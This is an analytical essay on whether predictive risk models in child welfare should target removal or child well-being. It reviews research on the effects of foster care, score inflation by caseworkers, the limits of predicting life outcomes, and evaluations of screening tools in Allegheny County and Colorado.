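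The benefit of removal also depends on how the child would fare at home. If a mother could get good addiction treatment while her son stayed with her, removing him would help him less. Gross and Baron doubt that home life for marginal children was worse in Michigan than it had been in Illinois, because help for families at home had expanded since the 1990s. However, that help doesn't seem to have achieved much. They estimated that sending a family to services without removing the child had mostly small and statistically insignificant effects. The same calculation left the estimated benefits of removal almost unchanged, which is some reassurance that those benefits didn't arise simply because strict investigators sent more families for help.

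The marginal child may also differ between studies. In Doyle's Chicago-area sample, 27 percent of the children entered care at some point. In Michigan, 2 percent of investigations led to a removal. The two figures measure different things, but the marginal child probably comes from a more dangerous home in a system that removes few children than in one that removes many. Gross and Baron looked for such a difference in risk and found little evidence of it. Even so, local practice determines which children are marginal, so a state that changed its practice would also change that group.

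Font and Gershoff conclude that the most rigorous research on removal finds mainly no effect, or a mixture of good and bad effects. That is a fair summary for marginal children, those for whom the decision to remove could go either way. It doesn't cover the clearest cases, where the main benefit of removal may be that the child survives, and nobody will run an experiment that leaves these children at home. Font and Gershoff cite a California study of children born from 1999 to 2006, in which those with an earlier maltreatment allegation were six times as likely as others to die from an intentional injury.

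### Moves, reunification and adoption

Researchers know less about permanency, because the investigator's role ends once the child is in care. Other staff and a judge decide how long the child stays, where the child lives, and who becomes the legal family. The rotation of investigators therefore makes removal nearly random, but not the decisions that follow. Doyle noted that his method couldn't measure the effect of a longer stay.

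Placement moves are the best-studied part of permanency, and several studies link them to behavior problems. But behavior problems can also cause moves, as when a boy has to leave a foster home because he hit his foster brother. In *The Impact of Placement Stability on Behavioral Well-being for Children in Foster Care*, Rubin, O'Reilly and colleagues (2007) used matching to address the possibility that the problems children bring into care might explain the earlier findings. Berger and colleagues count this study among those that tie unstable placements to worse outcomes, but in their own matched pairs they found no link between the number of placements and either behavior or test results. A simple count of placements is, as they say, a crude measure, because a move from an emergency shelter to a grandmother's home counts the same as a move out of a home that a child loved.

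The difference between Illinois and Michigan is a further hint that stability and shorter stays matter, but the data come from different decades and the states differed in many other ways.

Comparisons between reunified and adopted children also have a selection problem. Children go home when their parents have satisfied a court, so they return to the parents who recovered best. If they then do better than adopted children, the reason may be that their parents' problems were milder. The Michigan gains appeared after most children had gone home, but Gross and Baron compared removal with no removal, not reunification with adoption. That second comparison would have been difficult because about 85 percent of the marginal children who left care returned to their parents, while 8 percent were adopted and 5 percent went to a guardian, as Tess did.

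Adoption can also cause researchers to lose track of a child. Gross and Baron excluded children who were below school age when the agency investigated, because removal sharply reduced the chance that such a child ever appeared in Michigan's public school records. A likely reason is that about a third of foster children are adopted and may take a new surname, which breaks the link between their child welfare and school records, though some may instead have moved away or gone to private school. A developer who used school records to label well-being could therefore miss many of the children for whom permanent placement had worked. The problem may depend on how a state links its records, since Bald and colleagues found no significant effect of removal on enrollment in Rhode Island.

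Young people who reach adulthood in care tend to do badly, and campaigners for adoption often quote the figures. Font and Gershoff object when writers apply these figures to everyone who has been in foster care. In their data, only about 10 percent of those who had been in care stayed until adulthood, and the median age at leaving for the whole group was seven and a half. Teenagers who stay until adulthood have often suffered longer and more severe maltreatment and have more serious behavior problems. These also make it harder to find them an adoptive family, so their poor outcomes don't show how much a legal family would have helped.

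A fair test of adoption would need something like the rotation at a later stage. If judges received similar cases almost at random, and some gave up on reunification sooner than others, researchers could compare the children's later lives. Without such evidence, the case for using permanency as a stand-in for well-being depends mostly on reasoning about what children need. That reasoning is plausible, especially for a child who would otherwise move every few months, but a developer can't use it to estimate how much a permanent home improves a child's happiness or health.

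### Risk and benefit

Suppose a model predicts removal perfectly, and every removal it predicts is a response to real danger. A caseworker who sees a high score still doesn't know whether the child would do better in foster care than at home, because the score doesn't estimate how removal would affect the child.

Write Y(1) for a child's later well-being if the agency removes the child and Y(0) for the same child's well-being at home. For children with features X,

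Benefit of removal = E[Y(1) | X] − E[Y(0) | X]

The second term is the outcome without intervention, which Zhang and Coston asked language models to estimate. A correct estimate supplies only one of the two terms needed. The invented scores below show why the other term matters.

| Children | Average well-being at home | Average well-being after removal | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teenagers after years of neglect, when only a group home has space | 30 | 32 | 2 |
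| Three-year-olds with an addicted mother and a willing aunt | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Nine-year-olds in a chaotic home, very close to their father | 55 | 45 | −10 |

A model that predicts which children will do worst at home ranks the teenagers highest, but one that predicts which children would gain most from removal ranks the three-year-olds highest and gives a reason not to remove the nine-year-olds at all.

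Ranking by benefit could also do harm, because an agency that followed the ranking might stop trying to help the teenagers. They score low because the agency has nothing good to offer them, so the sensible response would be to find them something better than a group home.

In a 2007 article, Doyle came close to testing whether a score that predicts removal can also measure how much a child would benefit from it. He predicted each child's chance of placement from the allegation, the reporter, the child's age, sex and race, and the neighborhood. He then split the children at the median predicted chance and estimated the effect of removal in each half.

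| Outcome | Children less likely to enter care | Children more likely to enter care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Juvenile court appearance | +70 points | +17 points |
| Teenage birth | +46 points | +24 points |
| Share of quarters in work | 0 points | −23 points |
| Quarterly earnings | −$1,699 | −$1,226 |

If children with higher scores benefited more from removal, it should look better in the right-hand column on every row. It does look less harmful there for court appearances, births and earnings, but it looks more harmful for employment, and neither column shows a clear gain on any outcome. Most of these estimates are too imprecise to support firm conclusions. Only the first, 70 points, is significant at the 5 percent level, and it is too large to believe as it stands. Berger and colleagues split their matched pairs in a similar way and found no significant effect in either half, with only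 308 children in each.

Training a model to predict benefit directly would be much harder than training one to predict risk. The files record whether each child was removed but not whether removal helped, because nobody can observe the same child both removed and left at home. Researchers can estimate only average effects over large groups, and even Michigan's data are too limited for precise estimates in smaller ones. The estimated effect on math scores, 0.36 standard deviations, has a standard error of about 0.2. If Gross and Baron divided the pupils into ten equal groups, the standard error in each would grow by a factor of √10, to about 0.63, and an effect would have to exceed 1.2 standard deviations to be distinguishable from chance. A hotline model that gives scores from 1 to 20 divides children into twice as many groups.

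A model that predicts the benefit of removal would also become less accurate as conditions changed, because the benefit depends on the foster homes, treatment programs and courts that a county has at the time, and most of those facts are not in a family's file. A model trained on Illinois cases from the 1990s would have predicted that removal harms children in borderline cases. Following that prediction in Michigan twenty years later would have left children in homes where they were more likely to suffer further abuse.

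Predicting risk makes more sense when the decision is whether to investigate, since an investigator is likely to find more where danger is more likely. During a visit, the investigator can also see things that no file contains, such as the willing aunt. But the visit's value still depends on what can follow it, and the Michigan results for services without removal are discouraging.

Berger and colleagues argue that because placement does so little on average for children's development, agencies should continue to remove children only to keep them safe, not in the hope of giving them a better upbringing elsewhere. Once a child is in care, they want agencies to consider the child's other needs when choosing services.

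## Whether well-being can be measured and predicted well enough to be a target

A well-being target needs a score for nearly every child, and the score must still measure well-being once staff act on it. Several surveys and rating scales produce well-being scores for some children. Researchers have also tested how well anyone can predict grades, hardship and other parts of a child's life.

### Who answers, and for which children

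The fullest American source of data on these children's well-being is the National Survey of Child and Adolescent Well-Being (NSCAW), which Berger and colleagues used for their study of foster care. Since 1999, researchers have drawn three national samples of children from investigated families, with more than 5,000 children in each of the first two. Interviewers talk to the child, the current caregiver and the caseworker, give the child standard tests, and return over the next few years. The survey is unusual in including children whom agencies left at home. But an agency can't look up its own cases in it, and a sample of about 5,000 children is small compared with the 76,964 rows of data used to build Allegheny's first model.

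Many agencies assess foster children with CANS, the needs and strengths ratings behind the placement algorithm described earlier. Staff usually rate each item from 0 (no sign of a problem) to 3 (a problem that needs immediate action). Some agencies require the rating for every child in care, so it comes closest to a well-being label that a developer could use straight away.

States must survey older foster youths for the National Youth in Transition Database, but the survey follows only those who turn 17 in every third year, and only about half of them answered in the first round. School and health records cover far more children, because public schools test most pupils in reading and math every year from third to eighth grade, and Medicaid pays for most foster children's medical care. These records can show that a child reads poorly or takes an antidepressant, but not whether the child has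 anyone to talk to.

England collects more data on well-being. Councils report emotional and behavioral scores from the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, which carers fill in once a year for children who have been in care for at least twelve months. The charity Coram Voice and researchers at Oxford also run the Bright Spots surveys, in which children in care, some as young as four, say for themselves whether, for example, they trust their carers, see their family enough and know why they are in care. Councils choose whether to take part, and the answers are anonymous.

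| Source | Who answers | How often | Could it label every case? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSCAW | Child, caregiver, caseworker | Several times over some years | No, a national sample |
| CANS | Caseworker | About every six months | Yes, for children in care where the agency requires it |
| National Youth in Transition Database | The young person | At 17, 19 and 21 | No, older foster youths only |
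| School and health records | Schools, doctors and insurers | Yearly tests, and each visit | Mostly, but only for schooling and health |
| Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire (England) | Carer | Yearly | Nearly, for children aged 4 to 16 in longer-term care |
| Bright Spots (England) | The child | When a council takes part | No, anonymous and voluntary |

At ten, Tess would probably appear only in school and health records. Her CANS ratings would have stopped when her aunt became her guardian, and she will not be in foster care at 17. Well-being data are even scarcer for a hotline model, because most of the children it scores never enter care. Their only routine well-being data would come from schools and doctors, and linking those records to the hotline would raise the worry about surveillance.

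The sources that record children's own views are the hardest to turn into labels for a predictive model. Bright Spots can ask children whether they feel safe at home partly because no caseworker will see their answers next to their names. If a developer linked the answers to case files to create these labels, some children would answer differently.

### When a score sets someone's pay

Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, describe how a midwestern agency serving about 900 families and 1,300 children used CANS. Over eight months, they attended 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff. Caseworkers had to complete CANS within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, and every six months after that, rating the child's behavior over the previous 30 days.

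The CANS assessment was meant to identify a child's mental health needs and help plan services, and 12 of the 20 interviewees said the first assessment did this well. But the state also used an algorithm to turn the ratings into foster parents' pay, on the reasonable grounds that a child with greater needs takes more time and money to look after. Seventeen of the 20 discussed this use, and most knew CANS as the "rate-setting tool".

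If foster parents thought the rate was too low, caseworkers changed the ratings to produce a higher one. They had a reason to, since foster parents who couldn't afford to keep a child might end the placement. Ten interviewees said new caseworkers learned from colleagues how to adjust the scores. One supervisor said staff felt pressured to score children as needier than they were.

Under the payment rule, foster parents who took a boy to therapy and helped him calm down could also lose money at the next assessment because his score had improved. Workers were supposed to interview teachers and others who knew the child, but with high caseloads they often spoke only to the foster parents, who had the most to lose if they reported improvement.

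Write the recorded score as the child's real needs plus whatever the caseworker adds:

Recorded score = needs + markup

Suppose a boy's needs score should fall from 20 to 12 during a placement, but the caseworker adds 8 points to keep the foster parents' payment from being cut. His record shows 20 both times, and a developer who uses it as a label will conclude that the placement did not help him. If some foster parents bargain harder than others, a model trained on many such records will learn to predict the bargaining as well as the needs.

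Inflated scores also affected the children. A case manager described children being sent to therapy because of exaggerated ratings. The therapist asks a child why they are so sad, and the child answers, "I'm not sad."

This evidence comes from one agency, and nobody checked how many scores staff had changed or by how much. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) followed the same Wisconsin system for two years and also reports a conflict over placements. Caseworkers had to use the level of foster care that CANS recommended, though most said children did better with relatives than in the more restrictive settings it often recommended. The interviewees' jobs and years of experience match those in the first study almost exactly, so the two studies should probably count as one set of interviews.

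Another state might get more honest ratings by not tying foster parents' pay to CANS scores. But making the scores a predictive model's target would put a different pressure on the ratings. If officials judged the agency by how far scores fell, caseworkers would have a reason to rate children as healthier than they were, the reverse of what happened in Wisconsin.

Permanency ratings can become unreliable in the same way. The agency also had to rate each placement's progress toward a permanent home as good, fair or poor. According to a permanency consultant, setting a court date could raise the rating to "Good" even if the case then went on for three years. Removals and adoptions are harder to misreport because a judge has to sign an order.

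Staff much preferred another tool, Seven Essential Ingredients (7ei). A team met to score the child and caregivers on seven topics, such as relationships, self-regulation and "reasons to be", and then planned what to do next. Payments did not depend on the scores. The agency's leaders had refused to combine the scores into one index because they expected staff to manipulate a single number.

### Choosing the weights

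A developer who wants a single well-being target has to build the kind of index those leaders refused to build. Even if everyone rates honestly, the developer must choose how to weight the ratings, just as when combining safety with permanency.

Two invented children, Carla and Owen, are each scored from 0 to 100 on schooling and on contact with family. Carla is doing well at a good school but rarely sees her brothers. Owen sees his grandparents most days but is behind in class.

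| | Schooling | Contact with family | Index if schooling counts for 70% | Index if family counts for 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carla | 80 | 40 | 68 | 52 |
| Owen | 50 | 75 | 57.5 | 67.5 |

With a weight w on schooling, a child's index is

w × schooling + (1 − w) × contact with family

The two children have the same score when w is about 0.54. Owen looks worse off when w is higher, and Carla does when it is lower. If an agency gives its one place on a mentoring program to the child with the lower score, the developer's choice of w decides who gets it, and data about Carla and Owen can't show which weight is right.

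A permanency consultant at the Wisconsin agency told Saxena and colleagues that "everyone has a different compass for well-being." The consultant described a boy who lived with well-off foster parents in a five-bedroom house with a big backyard and a great school. He "completely shut down". The agency moved him to his aunt's two-bedroom home in Chicago, where five other children lived, and he thrived. An index built from housing and school quality would have recorded the move as a setback.

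One way to avoid choosing weights is to ask the child how satisfied she is with her life overall. That can work for a fourteen-year-old, but not for a baby. An older child may also call a bad placement fine because she dreads another move. Developers could instead train separate models for schooling, health and relationships and show staff all the results. Staff would then have to weigh the results against each other, but they would know they were doing it.

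### How far researchers can predict a child's life

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the largest test of prediction, the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict the same outcomes from the same data. The data came from 4,242 families who had a child in a large American city around 2000, not from child protection records. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and children, visited homes and given tests, which produced 12,942 variables per family from birth to age nine.

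The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. They could see the answers for half of the families and built their models on those. The organizers kept back the rest and used a final portion to score the models with

R² = 1 − (model's squared error ÷ squared error from guessing the average)

An R² of 1 means the model predicts perfectly, and an R² of 0 means it does no better than guessing the average for everyone. The right-hand column below converts R² into the reduction in typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error.

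| Outcome at fifteen | Best R² | Reduction in typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Family's material hardship | 0.23 | 12% |
| Child's grades | 0.19 | 10% |
| Child's grit (perseverance) | 0.06 | 3% |
| Eviction | 0.05 | 3% |
| Caregiver took job training | 0.05 | 3% |
| Caregiver laid off | 0.03 | 2% |

Complex methods improved predictions only slightly. A simple regression with four predictors came close to the best entries and beat many of the others. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, plus the outcome itself or a similar measure at age nine. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and nearly every team predicted poorly for the same children.

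These R² scores can't be compared directly with the AUC of 0.76 for Allegheny's removal model, because the two measures are on different scales. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* adds that R² is hard to compare even between outcomes within the Challenge, because some were more common than others. In the training data, 6 percent of families had an eviction, while 23 percent of caregivers took job training.

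If grades and predictions both followed bell curves, an R² of 0.19 for grades would correspond to an AUC of roughly 0.74 for picking out the tenth of children with the lowest grades. Allegheny's model is only slightly better at picking out children who will be removed, and it predicts over two years rather than six. For grit, the same calculation gives an AUC of about 0.63. Schooling may therefore be about as predictable as removal, so the Challenge doesn't show that well-being as a whole is harder to predict. A child's character or state of mind does seem much less predictable.

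A model with an AUC of 0.74 still makes many mistakes about individual children. Under the same assumption, if a school district flagged the 100 children in every 1,000 with the lowest predicted grades, about 29 of them would end up among the 100 with the lowest actual grades. The district would wrongly flag the other 71 and miss 71 children who did end up in that group.

Four years later, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out why the grade predictions had failed. They chose many children who had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood until her father died and her mother became depressed. Both events came after the last data that the teams could use. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4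 for Charles, but he reported 1.75. That term he was attending online school from the basement, where he played video games, and his grades recovered once his mother moved him back upstairs. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbor had got her ready for school every morning when she was small.

Lundberg and colleagues split the average squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

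Here Y is the child's real outcome and f(X) is the prediction. The first term on the right is the spread in outcomes among children who look identical in the data, and no method can reduce it without new information about them. The second is the model's error in predicting the average outcome for such children, which more data or a better method can reduce. The death of Bella's father belongs to the first term. In the interviews, what mattered was different in nearly every family, so they did not reveal a few missing questions that would have fixed the predictions.

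### Tests on agency files

Families in the Challenge had answered researchers' questions for years. Agencies have to work with their own files, which can be hard, as a test in England shows. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research center, built models with four councils that had three to seven years of data. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) lists the eight outcomes the models were meant to predict, all agency events, such as whether a child would have a child protection plan or enter care within a year.

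Before starting, the researchers set a pass mark of 0.65 for average precision. Precision is the share of flagged children who go on to have the outcome, and average precision combines it over every possible cutoff. None of the 24 models passed. Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that, on average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of the children they flagged did not go on to have the outcome.

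For seven of the eight outcomes, between 2 and 7 percent of children were at risk. If 50 children in 1,000 are at risk, a model with those average results flags 25 children, of whom 10 are at risk, and misses the other 40 at-risk children.

The English pass mark was strict, though. When 5 percent of children have an outcome, random guessing has an average precision of about 0.05. New York's earlier severe harm model, which was correct for about one in five of the children it flagged at one cutoff, would almost certainly have failed too. The English result is better evidence that these models shouldn't make decisions than that their predictions are uninformative.

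Models that predict well-being may do no better, since these models predicted events that the councils had recorded themselves and could label in every case. Adding text from social workers' reports helped some models and hurt others. Michael Sanders, who ran the center, suggested that staff turnover and new ways of working change how people write, so patterns in old reports no longer hold in new ones.

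Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, tested how well ratings and case notes at an American agency predicted a permanency outcome, whether children would go back to their parents. The ratings came from parents, who answered questions about their own attitudes to child-rearing, and from caseworkers, who scored family functioning, including how the children were doing, from −3 to +2. The notes covered 277 families. Software sorted the words in them into 19 topics and measured how much of each family's file concerned each topic.

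The best model built on ratings alone correctly predicted whether a family would be reunited in 86.4 percent of cases. More than 80 percent of families were reunited, so a second model reached the same accuracy by predicting reunification for everyone. The best ratings model identified 16.7 percent of the families who were not reunited, and the best model using only notes identified 35.7 percent.

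Those percentages are one family out of six and five out of fourteen. With so few families, the results can't show that notes are better than ratings, and they only weakly support the paper's recommendation to give up on predictive algorithms in child welfare. They do show that a model can have high accuracy even when it has learned almost nothing. Moon and colleagues also point out that the parents wanted their children back and the caseworkers' job was to help them, so both had reasons to give favorable ratings.

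### Language models and case notes

Language models extract information from case notes far better than topic counts do. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) reviews work in which language models sorted investigation reports by type of maltreatment, and their classifications matched those of human reviewers more closely than the reviewers' matched each other. These models only classify what a caseworker has already written, but they could still help with the missing labels, because a model could go through a thousand files and record for each one whether the child had friends or was going to school.

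In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with Toronto's Children's Aid Society, which worried that it was staying involved with some families for too long. They used Llama 3.1, a model that can run on local computers, to find notes about the goals in a family's service plan, such as a child growing up with parents who handled conflict well. The model could help show whether a case was moving toward its goals, but it failed to detect turns in a case that take a social worker's training to recognize, which is where staff most wanted help.

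Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, turned such labels into a score for each of 583 families, using 37,201 notes:

Risk score = 1 − (notes that show progress toward the family's goals ÷ all the family's notes)

A family with 60 notes, 24 of which don't show progress, scores 0.4. Unlike a removal, this outcome is related to whether life at home is getting better, but it depends on what the caseworker writes down. If the model counts a note about an unanswered voicemail as showing no progress, a family with a persistent caseworker may look worse than one whose caseworker rarely calls.

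Their main argument is that when an agency can help only a few families, a more accurate ranking directs more of the help to the group with the higher average score. A noisy ranking picks some families almost at random, so both groups get a share. The effect of accuracy is strongest when help is scarcest. In their simulation, two groups of equal size have average risks of 0.8 and 0.3, with a standard deviation of 1. By their formula, if about 3 percent of people get help, members of the first group get it 3.2 times as often as members of the second under a perfect ranking, but only 1.3 times as often under a very noisy one, with a correlation of about 0.2 between score and risk.

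Whether this is a problem depends on why the groups differ. If the first group really needs more help, an agency should want to send it there. In Toronto, families in the inner city averaged 0.443 and those in outer areas 0.385. If the difference comes from how teams write their notes, an agency using a more precise ranking will more consistently send scarce help to the wrong families.

The Toronto work used a small model from 2024, partly because the notes couldn't leave the agency. Today's best models would surely interpret the notes better, but they still couldn't determine how Tess is doing now from a file the agency closed years ago, or predict a death like that of Bella's father.

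### One child and the average of many

Much of the error in predictions about individual children cancels out across a group of several hundred, because unexpected good events, such as finding a mentor, roughly balance bad ones, such as a father's death.

Suppose children's scores on a well-being questionnaire have a standard deviation of 15 points, and a model predicts them as well as the best team predicted grades. A child with a predicted score of 50 could actually score anywhere from about 24 to 76. That range includes children who are thriving and children in serious trouble, so a caseworker should not treat the 50 as a fact about the child or make a drastic decision because of it.

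Now suppose an outside body surveys 400 children from each of two agencies. The margin of error on the difference between their averages is about 2 points, so a real gap of 4 points would probably show up. The surveyors need no prediction to find it. To judge it fairly, they can compare each agency's average with what a model predicts for its children, in the same way that an agency could check a provider's number of bad outcomes:

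| | Average score | Predicted average | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency A | 52 | 48 | +4 |
| Agency B | 58 | 60 | −2 |

Agency B's children are doing better, but Agency A seems to be doing more for the children it has.

Averaging removes most of the first kind of error that Lundberg and colleagues describe, the spread among children who look alike, but not the second, the model's error in predicting the average outcome for such children. If the model predicts outcomes that are too good for children with disabilities, an agency that takes in many of them will look bad however large the sample. Averaging also doesn't correct ratings that everyone inflates, or the bias from a low response rate if unhappy children are the ones who don't answer.

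The groups also have to be large. The same survey could compare children fostered by relatives with children fostered by strangers, or one therapy program with another, but it couldn't assess a single foster home with three children because the margin of error would be about 17 points.

Choosing a foster home falls somewhere in between. It concerns one child, but staff have to choose a home anyway, and a weak prediction may still be better than none. Suppose a model correctly predicts that children similar to the one being placed score 58 on average in one home and 48 in the other. The child then has about a 70 percent chance of doing better in the first home. This assumes that scores vary equally around both predictions, and that the child's deviation from the prediction in one home is unrelated to the deviation in the other. The prediction is useful as long as a caseworker can overrule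 it after meeting the child. The agency would also have to collect the scores separately from anything that affects foster parents' pay, because otherwise the homes with the best records might be the ones where the foster parents had asked for the least money.

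## What deployed tools changed, and which outcomes evaluators counted

Researchers can also judge a model by what changes once staff start using it. They have evaluated Allegheny County's hotline tool several times and have run randomized trials of similar tools elsewhere. Most of these evaluations count agency events much like the ones the models predict.

### Before and after in Allegheny County

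Stanford researchers Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince have evaluated the tool twice for the county. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes the first evaluation, of version 1. That evaluation compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016, before the launch, with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018.

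| Group | What counted as good screening | Result after the launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children screened out | Nobody referred the child again within two months | No improvement, and slightly worse for ages four to six |
| Children screened in | The agency opened a case, or it didn't and someone referred the child again within two months | Improved |

The share of children investigated had been falling before the launch and roughly leveled off after it. The decline for ages four to six may have been unrelated to the tool, because the county had just stopped requiring a home visit for children of that age.

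A new referral counts as a sign that the screener was wrong in the first row and right in the second. The county assumed that if nobody called again soon, there were "no safety and/or well-being issues". By these measures, screening out the teacher's call about Tess was correct, because the next call came fourteen months later. Investigating the neighbor's call was a mistake, because the caseworker closed the case and nobody reported Tess again for thirteen months.

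Case openings are the better measure because the investigators who decided whether to open a case never saw the score. But Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) notes that some of the improvement in accuracy faded over time.

The gap in case openings between Black and white children also narrowed, mainly because the agency opened more cases on white children. NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group that wants fewer removals, objected that "ensnaring more white children" is no way to reduce a disparity. The objection is weak if the added cases helped those children, but the evaluation didn't measure whether they did.

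The second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), covers a later version of the tool and follows children for 180 days. It compares about 20,000 children referred between October 2019 and March 2021 with the 31,000 referred before any tool existed. In the later group, the rate of new referrals was 1.2 percentage points lower among children whom staff had screened in and 1.4 points lower among those they had screened out. The removal rate for screened-in children was 2.7 points lower.

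Some of that would have happened without the tool, since removals also fell by 1.5 points after allegations of abuse, which the county must investigate whatever the score. The tool might explain the remaining 1.2 points. But the county had changed other policies, and the later period includes the first year of the pandemic, when teachers saw less of their pupils. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince say they can't fully separate the tool's effects from these other changes.

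### Racial gaps in investigations and removals

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied 93,650 Allegheny referrals made between 2010 and September 2019. Two of the three built the tool. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group's rate changed:

Effect on the gap = (rate for Black children after − before) − (rate for white children after − before)

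Before the tool's launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral if it involved a Black child. The tool's introduction cut this gap by 3.3 points. Year-by-year estimates show that the gap fell sharply at first and then rebounded. Among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, which staff investigate by default, the gap fell by 6 points and stayed lower.

In the simplest version of the calculation, investigation rates fell by about 4 percentage points for referrals involving Black children and by less than 1 point for other referrals. NCCPR's objection therefore doesn't fit the overall change in investigations, although the tool seems to have added white children at high risk of removal to the group investigated.

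The racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half. This estimate uses the mandatory investigations as a comparison group and is only marginally significant.

To check whether decisions had also become more accurate, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a screened-out referral as a false negative if the agency removed a child within six months. False negatives fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of referrals involving white children and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent of those involving Black children.

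A child in danger counts as a false negative only if somebody calls again and the agency acts. The number of false negatives falls automatically when staff investigate more high-scoring referrals, since a screened-in referral can't be a false negative. That drop may be a real gain, but it came with more investigations of high-scoring families that didn't lead to a removal.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also use removal to estimate the "unwarranted" racial gap, the gap between Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They measure that potential by whether the agency would place the child in foster care within six months if screeners left the child at home. If caseworkers remove Black children on weaker evidence, this measure will exaggerate the danger to Black children and make some of the unwarranted gap look warranted. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge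 that they assume removed children are victims, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this assumption is wrong, so comparing error rates before and after its introduction is still informative.

### Why a fall in removals is hard to interpret

Evaluators who count removals or new referrals are judging a tool by the agency's own actions, which the tool is meant to change. A removal rate can fall for three different reasons, as the earlier equation for removals implies.

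In this invented example, a county has 10,000 referred children and removes 950 of them. A year after it introduces a tool, it removes 860.

| Explanation | Harmed children | Harmed children removed | Unharmed children removed | All removals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the tool | 1,000 | 500 | 450 | 950 |
| Fewer children suffer harm | 800 | 400 | 460 | 860 |
| The agency misses more danger | 1,000 | 410 | 450 | 860 |
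| The agency removes fewer children needlessly | 1,000 | 500 | 360 | 860 |

The first and third explanations would be good news, but the second would mean that the agency left 90 more harmed children at home. The county's removal records look the same in all three cases. Hospital records could help to distinguish them. Injuries should fall if fewer children are harmed, probably rise if the agency misses more danger, and stay about the same if the agency has only stopped removing children needlessly. That last change would still greatly improve those children's lives, but neither set of records would measure the improvement.

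Evaluators also disagree about whether a rise or a fall in removals is an improvement, so a tool can get credit for either. Allegheny's developers expected good screening to make removals common among investigated children. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted fewer removals as an improvement. In one of their measures, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted an investigation that led to no removal as a false positive.

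*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial in Northampton County that covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. For a random share of the referrals, supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual records. With the score, there were more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer later referrals. Because assignment was random, the score very probably caused these changes. But a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom people might report, so some of the fall in referrals could follow from the extra placements. Even with random assignment, referral counts can't show whether the placements were good for the children.

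### The Colorado trial

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) takes its outcomes from outside the agency. The latest version, from February 2026, reports on a trial in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. The tool, also from Vaithianathan's team, had the same target and scale as Allegheny's.

Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which referrals to investigate. They could look up the score for about half of the households, chosen at random. A household stayed in the same group if someone referred it again. The trial covered 4,681 children, and workers wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

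To measure harm, Grimon and Mills matched the children to hospital records from the whole state. They counted six kinds of visits:

- emergency, urgent or trauma visits
- injuries
- emergency visits that better care might have prevented, such as some for asthma
- visits involving drugs or alcohol
- visits in which a doctor recorded maltreatment
- injuries from assault or self-harm

They left out the first 30 days after the referral, when an investigator might send a child to the doctor for an old problem. They then combined the six counts into a harm index:

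Harm index = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₆) ÷ 6

Each z is a child's number of visits minus the average for children whose scores were hidden, divided by the standard deviation for that group. This division keeps common types of visits from outweighing rare ones. The final index is rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1.

Children whose scores the teams could see had about 13 injury visits per 100 children, 21 percent fewer than the nearly 17 in the other group. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. All six types of visits were less common, but the difference in doctor-recorded maltreatment was well within what chance could produce. The index combining the six types was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). This is stronger evidence, although Grimon and Mills had registered only the six parts in advance and chose how to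 combine them later.

The agency's own records showed no detectable effect on new referrals or removals, so an evaluation that counted only those outcomes would have found no benefit. The trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals, but its size doesn't as easily explain the lack of a detectable effect on referrals. Grimon and Mills suggest that new referrals are a noisy measure because they depend on who happens to see the child. Referrals from police fell by 12.5 percent and referrals from school staff rose by 7.6 percent, though either change could be due to chance.

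This is the best evidence so far that a model trained on removals can help keep children from injury. It is much weaker evidence that removal was the right target, because the teams didn't follow the score. They investigated about 30 percent of referrals with or without it, and they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often, but seeing the score changed which children they chose. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, and 6 percent when it hadn't.

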